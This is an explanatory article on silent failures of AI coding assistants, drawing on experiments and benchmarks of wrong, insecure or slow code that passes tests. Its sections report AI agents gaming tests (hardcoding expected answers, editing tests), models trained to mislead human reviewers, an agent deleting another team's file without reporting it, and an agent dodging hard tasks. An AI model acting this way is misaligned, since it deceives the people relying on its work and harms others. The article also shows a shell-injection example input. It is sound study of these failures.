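The resulting values are completely predictable because they count the rows, although Twiss describes them as essentially random. Someone who opened the table expecting prices would probably notice a column that read 1, 2, 3, but the pattern is easier to miss once another program has summarised the column. For a table of n rows, the average of the false column is (n + 1)/2 whatever the prices were, so a file with 199 rows would give an average of 100, which would look quite reasonable for a price index.

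### Results for the other models

GPT-5 made this kind of repair in all ten trials, while GPT-4 never did. In three trials GPT-4 returned an explanation that the column was probably missing from the data, despite the instruction to return only code. In six it wrote code that, if the column was missing, would either raise an error or fill the new column with an error message. In the remaining trial it repeated the original code.

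Twiss counts all ten of GPT-4's answers as useful, but the last one wasn't, because the program still failed in the same way as before. The failure was visible, though, so GPT-4 produced nine useful answers and no silent errors.

He thought GPT-4.1 arguably did even better. In nine of its ten trials, it printed a list of the table's columns and added a code comment suggesting that he check whether the one he wanted was there.

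Twiss also tried Anthropic's Claude models, but he reports those results in much less detail and gives no counts. The older models in effect gave up on the problem, while the newer ones sometimes solved it and sometimes hid it. This pattern differs somewhat from that of the GPT models, because the newer Claude models also gave some better answers than the older ones.

### What ten trials can establish

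Ten trials are enough to show a real difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on this prompt. GPT-5 made the silent repair in all ten, which would have a less than 5% chance of happening if its true rate were below 74% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). GPT-4 never made it, which would be equally unlikely if its true rate were above about 26%.

But these were ten trials of a single task, so they don't show how often GPT-5 hides a missing column in other programs, let alone whether coding assistants in general are getting worse. Twiss bases the larger claim on his own experience. A task that might have taken five hours with AI and ten without it now often takes seven or eight hours or longer, according to a passage quoted when brianpeiris (2026) shared the article on a programming forum. The article's different headline there, *Newer AI Coding Assistants Are Failing in Insidious Ways*, fits the test better.

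He also graded the answers himself. This matters little for GPT-5, whose answers were all of one kind, but more for deciding which answers count as useful. A grader who cared mainly about whether the model followed instructions would have marked down the three trials in which GPT-4 added an explanation.

Programmers who discussed the article online made the related objection that Twiss had asked for a fix and forbidden commentary, so GPT-5 had arguably done what he wanted, while an older model that ignored his instructions got the credit. This objection has some merit. A person who gives an impossible order and bans questions should expect a poor result, and `index_value` might conceivably have meant the row number, in which case GPT-5's guess was right.

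The objection doesn't explain the results for GPT-4.1, however. GPT-4.1 put its warning in a code comment, and six of GPT-4's answers also contained only code but would have made the problem visible. The prompt ruled out discussing the missing column, but a program could still report it. Whether a program reports the missing data or fills it in matters more than whether the model obeyed the ban on commentary.

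The test also left out the data file, which a programmer would normally have, so the models saw only the code and the error message. A coding agent can open the file, list its columns and find that `index_value` is missing, although it still has to decide whether to report this or work around it. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with agents or with models later than those Twiss used, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model.

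The most similar benchmark, *Radar* (2025), measures whether models notice and handle faults in tables. It covers empty entries, placeholder values such as 9999, implausibly extreme values, inconsistent formats and contradictions such as an end time before a start time. These faults all occur in columns that exist, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still invent a substitute for a missing column.

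### Columns that exist but answer another question

Choosing the wrong column can produce a silent error even when the data are complete. In KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, ChatGPT reported an average delivery time of 2.6 days. The average was 6.09 days when measured from the day the customer placed the order. Both calculations were valid, but ChatGPT measured from a later date.

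A test can catch this mistake, although KDnuggets concludes that no test ever will and that the only way to catch it is to compare the question with the column names. A test with one order, placed on 1 March and delivered on 7 March, would expose the error if the expected answer were six days. But whoever writes the test must first decide what "delivery time" means, and someone who had done that would probably have put the definition in the question.

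Sometimes the question is ambiguous. Online Journalism Blog's *I tested AI tools on data analysis* (2025) used a dataset with two measures of the gender pay gap, so a question about "the pay gap" could refer to either column. "Average" was also ambiguous, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all used the mean. These cases resemble Voss's server log, where different runs counted different things. Twiss's case is simpler, because his program named a column that was not in the file.

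### Training on what users accept

Twiss offers a guess about the cause. Developers can train coding assistants on how users respond to suggestions. Code that runs and that the user accepts counts as a success, and code that crashes or that the user rejects counts as a failure. This works while users can tell good code from bad. As more inexperienced programmers began using the assistants, Twiss argues, they accepted code that merely avoided errors, and training reinforced whatever had produced it.

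Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose inexperienced users accept a silent repair 80% of the time and a warning about missing data 10% of the time, because the warning doesn't give them a working program. Experienced users accept the silent repair 10% of the time and the warning 60% of the time. If a share f of users are inexperienced, the average acceptance rates are

silent repair: 0.8f + 0.1(1 − f)

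warning: 0.1f + 0.6(1 − f)

When f is 20%, the warning does better, 50% to 24%. When f is 60%, the silent repair does better, 52% to 30%. The two are equal when f is about 42%. Above that, training favours the silent repair, even if the model and the task stay the same and no user knowingly prefers wrong code.

Some developers do train on users' reactions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple version for code completion. If the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, the software records a success. If the user does something else or waits ten seconds, it records a failure. So a wrong suggestion that the user accepts and deletes the next day gets the same reward as a correct one.

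Cursor, which makes a code editor, also uses a longer-term measure. Its March 2026 post *Real-time RL for Composer* describes retraining its coding agent, Composer, on live reactions from users. The retrained agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Counting edits that stay in the code is better than counting keystrokes, because it penalises code that users later throw away. But a silent error also stays in the code until somebody finds it, so both figures could improve either because the edits got better or because the mistakes got harder to notice.

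Cursor found different faults in its own training. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) explains that on hard tasks, Composer learned to produce broken tool calls, which the software couldn't carry out. Cursor had been filtering these out of the training data, so the model wasn't penalized for failing this way. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. According to Daily Dose of Data Science's *RL course part 13*, Cursor fixed both problems by changing the rewards, counting broken calls as failures and adjusting how it scored requests for clarification.

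A broken tool call is a loud error, and a question would have been the ideal response to Twiss's missing column. Training on user reactions can therefore make a model too cautious as well as too eager to produce something that runs. An earlier Cursor model, which makes suggestions as a programmer types, also became more selective. Cursor's *Tab RL* reports that it made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model mostly left out ones they would have rejected.

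None of this shows how OpenAI trained GPT-5, and Twiss has no direct evidence that users' acceptance of bad code caused its answers. Closer attention to instructions or training on programming exercises could have produced the same result. Nearly all such exercises have a solution, so they reward an attempt over a warning, much as the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined reward a guess. Running Twiss's prompt again without the ban on commentary would at least show how much that instruction mattered.

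### An experiment with two easy tests

The best-known controlled experiment on this kind of training predates Twiss's article and used much weaker models than today's. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Because ratings are expensive, developers normally train on an automatic substitute for them. The experiment therefore involves three measures: whether an output is correct, whether a person approves it, and whether it earns the reward used in training.

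For the programming part, the researchers first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model for writing code, to imitate correct solutions to problems from a benchmark called APPS. The problems have an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

They had too few human ratings of programs to build a substitute for human judgement in the usual way. In a pilot study, people judged a program mainly by trying it on a few easy inputs, writing 2.4 simple tests on average. So they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements. Full correctness had a correlation of only 0.49.

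Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that people approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

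Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The second row counts silent errors relative to a human reviewer. It covers only problems that the model got wrong both times, so the change can't come from a different mix of right and wrong answers. The students weren't taking less care, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

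Training had changed the programs in ways that made the students' tests less useful. In one example, the original model's program failed the first test a student wrote but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests for that problem. The trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so students relied more on running them.

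The programs also contained fewer of the faults that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, which makes Python halt. Training had reduced the errors that are easy to notice without making the programs more likely to be correct.

In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing all the tests. Correctness improved and the programs misled people much less, which suggests that the weak reward was responsible. But the experiment had only ten judges, and although nine of them made more mistakes after the training, the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). And since the reward was two easy tests, the experiment is more direct evidence about training on a weak test suite than about training on people's approval.

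### The dispute over the experiment

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found a more serious problem in the experiment's code, which had cut off much of the information the models needed. The problem was worst in the other half of the study, where a model answered questions about long stories. In roughly 87% of cases, the part of the story the model received didn't contain enough information to find the right answer. The automatic judge that supplied the reward received none of the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it.

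The critics reran one version of this question-answering experiment with the full stories and a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and rewards no longer rose while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming experiment.

The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and no program could be longer than 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the length limit could have encouraged dense code that was hard to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming. The run that rewarded full correctness misled people much less, which supports their view if that run had the same limits.

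*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that popular training software often cuts text short, and that they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to read it. Both may be true, but the original study presented its method as standard practice and mentioned neither limit. We can now learn little about well-run training from its question-answering results. The programming result is more credible, though the increase from 29.6% to 47.9% was measured on one small model in one unusual setup and shouldn't be applied to current assistants.

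The critics agree that training on feedback clearly can create an incentive to mislead people, and they write that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their users' reactions. They distinguish these reactions from the ratings of paid annotators, who can have better instructions and more time. Twiss's conjecture is about users' reactions, so the critique does not settle it.

### Why the scanner is different

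GPT-5's repair and the scanner's false 8 both came from software filling a gap with the nearest available match. The scanner used a stored shape, and GPT-5 used a similarly named part of the table in Twiss's program. But the Xerox encoder followed a fixed rule for matching shapes and wasn't trained to please readers, so a reader who overlooked a false 8 didn't make the encoder more likely to produce another.

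Someone who added up the columns in scanned cost tables would therefore have caught the same share of wrong digits every year. In Wen's experiment, training made the model's errors harder for students to catch with tests. The original model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. After the model was trained on two easy tests, many of its faulty programs passed several of the students' tests. The students were no worse at testing, but the model had been trained to pass tests like theirs.

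## Software repairs that are submitted or pass tests but are wrong

The easiest check on a coding agent's repair is whether the agent produced a patch. A dashboard can count the runs that ended with one without anyone reading the code or running a test. Teams often have little else to go on, because a new bug rarely comes with a trustworthy test for its fix. *Confident and Wrong* measured how misleading this count can be.

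### Patches that look finished

The study tested four language models on 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. Each model attempted each problem five times, starting from a fresh copy of the code each time, for a total of 250 runs per model. A patch counted as solving the problem if it passed the benchmark's tests.

The fourth column of this table follows from the two before it.

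| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that solved the problem | Submitted patches that failed | Problems on which all five patches failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 33% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 29% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 82% | 33 |

Gemini solved more problems than GPT-5, and its submitted patches were right more often than any other model's. Ranking the models by how often they submitted a patch would still have put GPT-5 first and Gemini last.

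*Confident and Wrong* calls a problem a "silent semantic failure" when a model submits a patch in all five runs and every patch fails. Such problems account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's. This measure excludes wrong patches for problems that the model solved at least once, although these patches look just as finished. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so all of its roughly 139 failed runs would have looked like successes on a dashboard.

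The same measure understates how often Gemini, which the study credits with failing honestly, produced wrong patches. Only 16% of its failed runs were counted as silent semantic failures, but about 50 of the 125 failed runs (40%) ended with a wrong patch. When Gemini submitted no patch, it had not always recognised that it had no solution. On one problem in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, it repeated the same search commands in all five runs until it reached the limit of 250 steps. Those runs wasted computing time, but the error was loud because they produced no patch that anyone could install.

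The benchmark's tests caught all of these wrong patches, but a team using an agent on a new bug would not have all of those tests. As *SWE-ABS* (2026) explains, the benchmark combines each project's existing tests with tests the developers added with their fix. The added tests usually don't exist until somebody has solved the problem. *Confident and Wrong* doesn't report how many of the wrong patches the existing tests alone would have caught.

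### The same wrong idea in every run

On almost every problem, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. The wrong patches for a given problem also resembled each other. When GPT-5 failed a problem five times, two of its patches for that problem had, on average, 36% of their combined code tokens in common, compared with 5% for patches to different problems.

The study describes these patches as nearly identical, which is too strong for an overlap of 36%. Two patches for the same problem will also share some file and variable names, whether the idea behind them is good or bad. The individual cases are better evidence that the models kept making the same mistake.

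One of these cases comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, the library silently converted it to another type. The correct fix was to delete the conversion, which took four lines. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 misread the problem the same way in about seven steps. Library developers often warn users before changing how something works, so a reviewer could easily find this patch sensible. Rerunning the agent and comparing the answers would not have revealed the error, because the answers agreed.

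In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 problems from the same benchmark to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, three times each. They examined 243 failures by hand and found a similar pattern. The models were best at finding the faulty part of the program. They went wrong most often in deciding what to change, and next most often in understanding the problem. Sometimes they followed a speculative suggestion from the user who had reported the bug. A patch of this kind changes the right part of the program for the wrong reason, so it is harder to recognise as wrong than a patch in an unrelated file.

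Jiang and colleagues recorded 243 failures in 900 runs, a rate of 27%. In *Confident and Wrong*, the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models failed in 47% of runs on average, although both studies used the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues drew theirs at random, while *Confident and Wrong* took ten from each of five projects. GPT-5's 44% is therefore only a rough guide even to its performance on this one benchmark. All the models in both studies are older than today's leading ones, which would presumably solve more of the problems, so neither study shows how often a current model submits a wrong patch.

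### Extra instructions and a bug that was already fixed

*Confident and Wrong* tested two instructions meant to make the agent think about the problem before editing anything, which might help if a misreading causes the wrong patch. One told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan for the fix. It barely changed the success rates, which went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5.

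The other instruction, tried only on GPT-5, was to write and run a small test that failed because of the bug. The success rate barely changed, from 44.4% to 44.0%, but the number of problems on which all five patches failed fell from 19 to 16. GPT-5 did slightly better on three of the projects and worse on the other two, where writing the test first seems to have used up effort it needed for the fix.

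The results are probably weak because the agent's plan, test and patch all come from the same reading of the bug report. If that reading is that Astropy needs a warning, the agent will write a test that checks for a warning, and its patch will pass.

The study also tested what agents do when no repair is needed. For ten of the problems, each model received the original bug report and code that already contained the developers' correct fix. The right response was to try to reproduce the bug, find that it was gone and submit nothing. Instead, the models submitted changes to the correct code in 60 to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, at 60%.

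Some of those changes may have been harmless, because the study counted any patch that was not empty. The bug report also implied that there was something to fix. But out-of-date bug reports are common in real projects, and someone still has to review an unnecessary patch. GPT-5's repair of Twiss's missing column was similar, in that reporting the problem would have been more useful than changing the code.

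### What "plausible" means in program repair

Researchers were writing software that repairs other software long before language models could do it. The early systems generated many small changes to a faulty program and kept any that made it pass its tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call a patch "plausible" if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite. This meaning is narrower than having the form of a correct output, because the patch must pass the tests.

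Qi and colleagues examined the patches that three such systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, had reported as successes. Most were not plausible, because the patched programs gave wrong outputs on the tests themselves. Faults in the evaluation software had let them through. The overwhelming majority of the patches were incorrect and amounted to deleting part of what the program did.

A patch can pass a test by deleting code. Suppose a program crashes whenever it saves a file whose name contains an accent, and the only test for this checks that the program keeps running. Deleting the instruction that saves the file will make the test pass. To show how weak the tests were, Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only delete functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier systems, and at least as many plausible ones.

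The early systems did not model what a program was for, so their results are of little use in estimating how often a language model will write a bad patch. The results are more useful as evidence about the tests, which accepted programs that had lost some of their functions. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that until around this time researchers had seldom judged repair systems by whether their patches were correct, and that much of the later work went into generating extra tests.

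### How many passing patches are wrong

The same doubt applies to SWE-bench. Several groups have re-examined patches that passed, looking for errors the tests had missed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two of these earlier audits. One manually reviewed patches by SWE-Agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. The other examined three later systems and found a flaw in how the benchmark validated patches.

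*SWE-ABS* added new tests to the benchmark because the old ones had two weaknesses. Some tests never run the code that a patch changed. Others run it but accept code that is only superficially correct, just as a test using the list 0, 6, 9 passes the averaging program that skips the first number. To find the second kind, the researchers had software write wrong patches that still passed, then write tests that rejected them. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an automated auditor to look for a test that the developers' own patch would pass and the agent's patch would fail. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot software, cites another audit that compared how the two patches behaved.

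| Audit | Reason for counting a patch as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent with GPT-4, in *What's in a Benchmark?* | A manual review found it incorrect | 12.75% of 251 patches |
| Three later systems, in *What's in a Benchmark?* | It was incorrect but passed because of the validation flaw | 7.8% of passing patches |
| *SWE-ABS* | It failed the added tests | 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches |
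| *SWE-Proof* | A new test separated it from the developers' patch | 26.8% of passing patches |
| Behaviour comparison, in *RoboBugBench* | It behaved differently from the developers' patch | 29.6% of passing patches |

The percentages are higher in the last two rows partly because a patch can differ from the developers' version without being wrong. For example, the developers' averaging program might return 0 for an empty list, while an agent's version stops with an error. If the bug report doesn't mention empty lists, either choice may be acceptable, but a test based on the developers' version would reject the agent's.

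The *SWE-ABS* researchers found this problem in their own tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), which reviews the audits, they inspected the tests they had added for all 500 problems, and in 53 cases the tests required some peculiarity of the developers' patch. They removed or revised these tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches on which the 19.8% figure is based.

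The benchmark's original tests can be unfair in the same way. When human reviewers selected the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from a pool of 1,699, they flagged 61.1% of the pool for tests that might reject a good patch. Some unfair tests still got through. OpenAI later had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems on which models had given inconsistent results, and the engineers found tests that required a particular implementation or something not mentioned in the bug report. Jiang and colleagues also found correct patches among the failures they examined. A few of the patches counted as wrong in *Confident and Wrong* may therefore be correct.

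The lower figures in the table are probably the safer estimates of how many passing patches were wrong. Even at 7.8%, about one passing patch in 13 would contain an error, and the test results would not show which one.

*RoboBugBench* also cites a finding that 77% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified have at least one incorrect patch that passes the tests. This figure measures gaps in the tests, not how often agents submit such patches. *RoboBugBench* looked for incorrect passing patches in its own benchmark, which runs the repaired software in a physics simulation, and got a worse result than SWE-bench.

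### Security faults behind passing tests

A program can do everything its users want and still be unsafe, because an attacker will give it inputs that no ordinary user would. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* looked for patches with this kind of fault. The researchers ran seven agent frameworks, programs that organise the work of one or more language models, on 150 security tasks in Python and got 1,030 usable runs.

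Each patch went through four checks. The first two were whether the code was valid Python and whether it passed the available functional tests. The third was Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for known security weaknesses. The fourth gave the patch a risk score, which rose if, for example, text from a user could reach a dangerous command. The last two checks flagged 252 patches that had passed the first two, and a manual review confirmed that 170 of them were insecure.

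One of the tasks was to repair a program that built a command from outside input and passed it to the operating system's shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The agent renamed some variables and added a limit on the length of the input, but it left the dangerous call in place. A minimal version of such a patch, for a program that checks whether another computer is reachable, might look like this:

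```
def check(host):
    if len(host) > 50:
        raise ValueError("name too long")
    subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)
```

If a user enters `example.com`, the shell runs `ping -c 1 example.com`, as the programmer intended. But the shell treats a semicolon as a separator between commands. If an attacker enters `example.com; cat passwords.txt`, the shell runs the ping and then prints the password file. The input has 30 characters, so the length limit doesn't stop it.

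A safe repair would change the last line to `subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host])`. This version starts the ping program without a shell and passes it the whole input as the name of a computer. No computer has a name like that, so the ping fails. Both versions give the same result for `example.com`, and the tests in the study used only harmless inputs.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, most often by keeping an existing dangerous call. In another 36, it added a protection that an attacker could get around. For example, one agent tried to confine a program to a single folder by comparing file paths as plain text. A check that a path begins with `/data/app` also accepts `/data/app-private/keys`, which is in a different folder. In the remaining 52 cases, the agent introduced a new weakness, such as a password written directly into the program.

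A weak protection can be worse than none if it makes a reviewer think the problem has been dealt with. The length limit in the ping example has this effect because it looks like a security measure. Some of the frameworks assigned one copy of the model to plan the work, another to write the code and a third to review it. In the confirmed cases, the reviewing copy rarely objected. In one case, the plan didn't restrict which files a user could open, the code followed the plan, and the reviewing copy checked only that the program worked.

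The 170 cases are 16.5% of the runs, but that isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure patches, because the researchers chose many of the later tasks to find more examples of particular faults. They also reviewed only patches that the scanner or the risk score had flagged, so they could have missed weaknesses in the rest. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the study appeared in September 2026. Using one model also makes it hard to interpret the finding that 107 of the 170 cases came from tasks on which at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness.

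The researchers doubt that better test coverage alone would remove such faults. They are right if coverage means running more of the code, because the harmless inputs already ran the dangerous line. A test that entered a semicolon and a second command would have exposed the fault. But somebody has to think of that attack before writing the test, and an agent that had thought of it would probably have written a safer patch.

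### A database that gave the right answers too slowly

Most tests don't record how long a program takes, so they can miss slow code. A March 2026 benchmark compared SQLite, a widely used database program, with a version that a language model had rewritten in the Rust programming language. The rewrite passed its tests, but a lookup that took SQLite 0.09 milliseconds took the rewrite 1,815 milliseconds, about 20,000 times as long.

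A database can find a row in two ways. If it keeps the rows in order of an identifying number, it can start near the middle, check whether the target number is higher or lower, and rule out half of the remaining rows at each step. Real databases use a branching structure that rules out even more at a time. Without that order, the database has to read every row and check its number, which programmers call a full-table scan.

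For a table of n rows, halving takes about log₂ n steps, while a full scan takes up to n.

| Rows in the table | Steps by halving | Steps in a full scan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

The rewrite used full scans for lookups where SQLite goes almost straight to the row. Both methods return the same row, so a test that checks only the answer passes with either. Tests also tend to use small tables, on which even a full scan seems instant. The scans may not account for all of the difference in speed, since a new program can be slow in many other ways.

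Unlike the scanner that produced a false 8, the Rust program gave correct answers. But it was too slow, and speed is a requirement so obvious to database users that nobody had put it in a test. A test that ran the same lookup in both programs and allowed the rewrite ten times as long as SQLite would have exposed the problem immediately. In a busy application, the delay would soon have become obvious, although by then other software might have depended on the rewrite.

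### Agents that game the tests

The patches described so far passed because the tests happened to miss their faults. An agent can also cheat on the tests. If it knows that the averaging program will be tested on the list 4, 8, 9, it can write a program that returns 7 for that list and does not average any other. It might also edit the test so that every answer passes. Researchers call this "reward hacking", which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

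Gaming makes a test result much less informative. If a program written to solve the general problem passes ten varied tests, it will probably handle many other inputs too. A program that stores the ten expected answers will also pass, but that is no evidence that it can handle any other input. The patches Qi and colleagues examined show that software can exploit a weak test without anything like an intention to cheat. A current agent, however, can read the tests and work out what they require.

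How often this happens is hard to measure because a successful hack looks like a real solution. Researchers usually rely on people or other language models to spot hacks, and Efroni points out that both can be unreliable. He instead plants a loophole in each task and uses software to monitor it, so any agent that uses the loophole is caught automatically. This method misses any unplanned loopholes an agent might find.

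The way instructions describe success can greatly affect whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated too.

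Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no earlier work shown, where 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A team that lets its agents read rejected patches may therefore spread the cheating methods it wanted to stop.

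The best recent comparison of individual models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives agents 25 ordinary tasks in which cheating is possible and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

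Unlike the studies of wrong patches, this one covers current models, and it shows that frequent cheating is not inevitable. Small differences between models mean little because the study used only 25 tasks. A model that always cheated on one task and never on the others would score 4%, almost the same as the 4.1% scored by both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal reports that the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. The gap between these two models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

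Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, as well as passing tests with bad code. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check of the free space would have shown that the task was complete, and the other team would have found out about the deletion when its own work failed.

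## Trading programs that reviewers accept although they behave wrongly

Programmers often read code before they install it, because a careful reader can find faults that no test covers. Some teams now give this job to a language model. In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) measured how well this kind of review works on trading programs, which decide when to buy and sell. They asked models to write code from a trader's plain-language instructions and ran it to see whether it behaved as instructed. Then they had another model read and judge the code.

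### Comparing two programs bar by bar

The researchers wrote 20 building blocks for trading strategies, such as signals to buy and rules for limiting losses, and used software to combine them into reference programs. A language model then described each reference program in 40 to 120 words of trading-desk slang, including every number in the rules. The model under test wrote its own program using only this description and a guide to the trading software.

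Both programs traded on the same two years of bitcoin prices and paid the same fees. The prices come in 15-minute bars, each of which records, among other things, the highest and closing prices. At the end of each bar, a program returns a position from 1 (fully invested) through 0 (no position) to −1 (a full bet on a falling price). It can also set a stop-loss, a price at which the trading software will close the position during the next bar.

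The main measure is called ActionMatch:

ActionMatch = (active bars on which both programs want the same position) / (all active bars)

A bar is active if at least one of the programs holds a position or tries to open one. Suppose 100 bars out of 1,000 are active and the programs disagree on ten of them. ActionMatch is then 90/100 = 0.90. If idle bars counted, the score would be 0.99, and a program that never traded would score about 0.90 because it would match the reference on the idle bars.

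In the study, a program counts as a silent failure if it runs without an error but has an ActionMatch below 0.9. The definition leaves out profit, which would be a misleading measure. The median reference program lost 35.1% over the two years, mostly because of trading costs, so a faulty program that never traded would have left the trader better off than a faithful copy.

### Programs that ran and programs that matched

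Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, attempted 200 of the 800 tasks because the budget did not cover the rest. The table compares all five models on those 200.

| Model | Ran without an error | Matched on every bar | Failed silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 8.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 95.5% | 4.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 63.5% | 0.5% | 61.5% |
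| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.0% | 0% | 33.0% |

Opus 5.5 made no loud errors, so a trader who checked only whether its programs ran would have found nothing wrong. But the last column is a poor way to rank models. The smallest Qwen model has a lower rate of silent failures than GPT-5.4-mini only because two-thirds of its programs crashed; all the others ran but failed silently.

The 0.9 threshold is a convention, and the silent failure rate depends on it. Opus 5.5 wrote 115 programs that matched the reference exactly, 55 that failed silently and 30 in between, which differed from the reference on at most a tenth of the active bars. Counting those 30 as failures would raise the model's silent failure rate from 27.5% to 42.5%. For GPT-5.4-mini on all 800 tasks, the rate rises from 65.5% with a threshold of 0.8 to 84.0% with a threshold of 0.99.

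The weaker models mostly understood what the trader wanted. In a separate test without Opus 5.5, the models also received the list of building blocks and had to say which ones the message described. Three of the four got about 94% of the details right. But when a model identified every detail correctly and its program ran, 79% of those programs failed silently.

Rules that depend on the past were difficult to carry out. A program may have to remember the price at which it bought, or how long ago it last sold, across hundreds of bars. GPT-5.4-mini's average ActionMatch fell from 0.73 on the fifth of tasks with the shortest memory spans to 0.42 on the fifth with the longest. Opus 5.5 scored between 0.86 and 0.92 regardless of the span, so its remaining mistakes must have another cause.

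These rates come from one market, one period and a single attempt at each task. Some mismatches may come from ambiguous instructions. The researchers had another model read each message and identify the building blocks it described, but a message can make the right blocks clear and still leave a detail unspecified. Opus 5.5 may also have had an advantage because it helped write the reference library and the guide.

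There is also no human baseline yet. A professional programmer working from the same slang might misread or mishandle some of the rules too, so the 27.5% figure doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 is worse than a person at this job.

### A breakout that never happens and a stop that keeps moving

Wang and colleagues found both faults below when they inspected silent failures. The prices are invented to show how each fault works.

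A program that follows a breakout rule buys when the price rises above its recent range. Suppose it should buy when a bar closes above the highest price of the previous three bars. Those bars had highs of 100, 102 and 101, and the current bar has a high of 106 and a close of 105. The program should buy because 105 is above 102.

If `highs` is a list of the highs so far, ending with the current bar, these two lines calculate the level correctly and incorrectly:

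```
level = max(highs[-4:-1])   # the three bars before this one
level = max(highs[-3:])     # the last three bars, including this one
```

The incorrect line takes the highest of 102, 101 and 106, so the level becomes 106 and the close of 105 does not exceed it. No other close can exceed the level either, because the level includes the current bar's high, and a bar never closes above its own high. The program will therefore never buy, however far the price rises.

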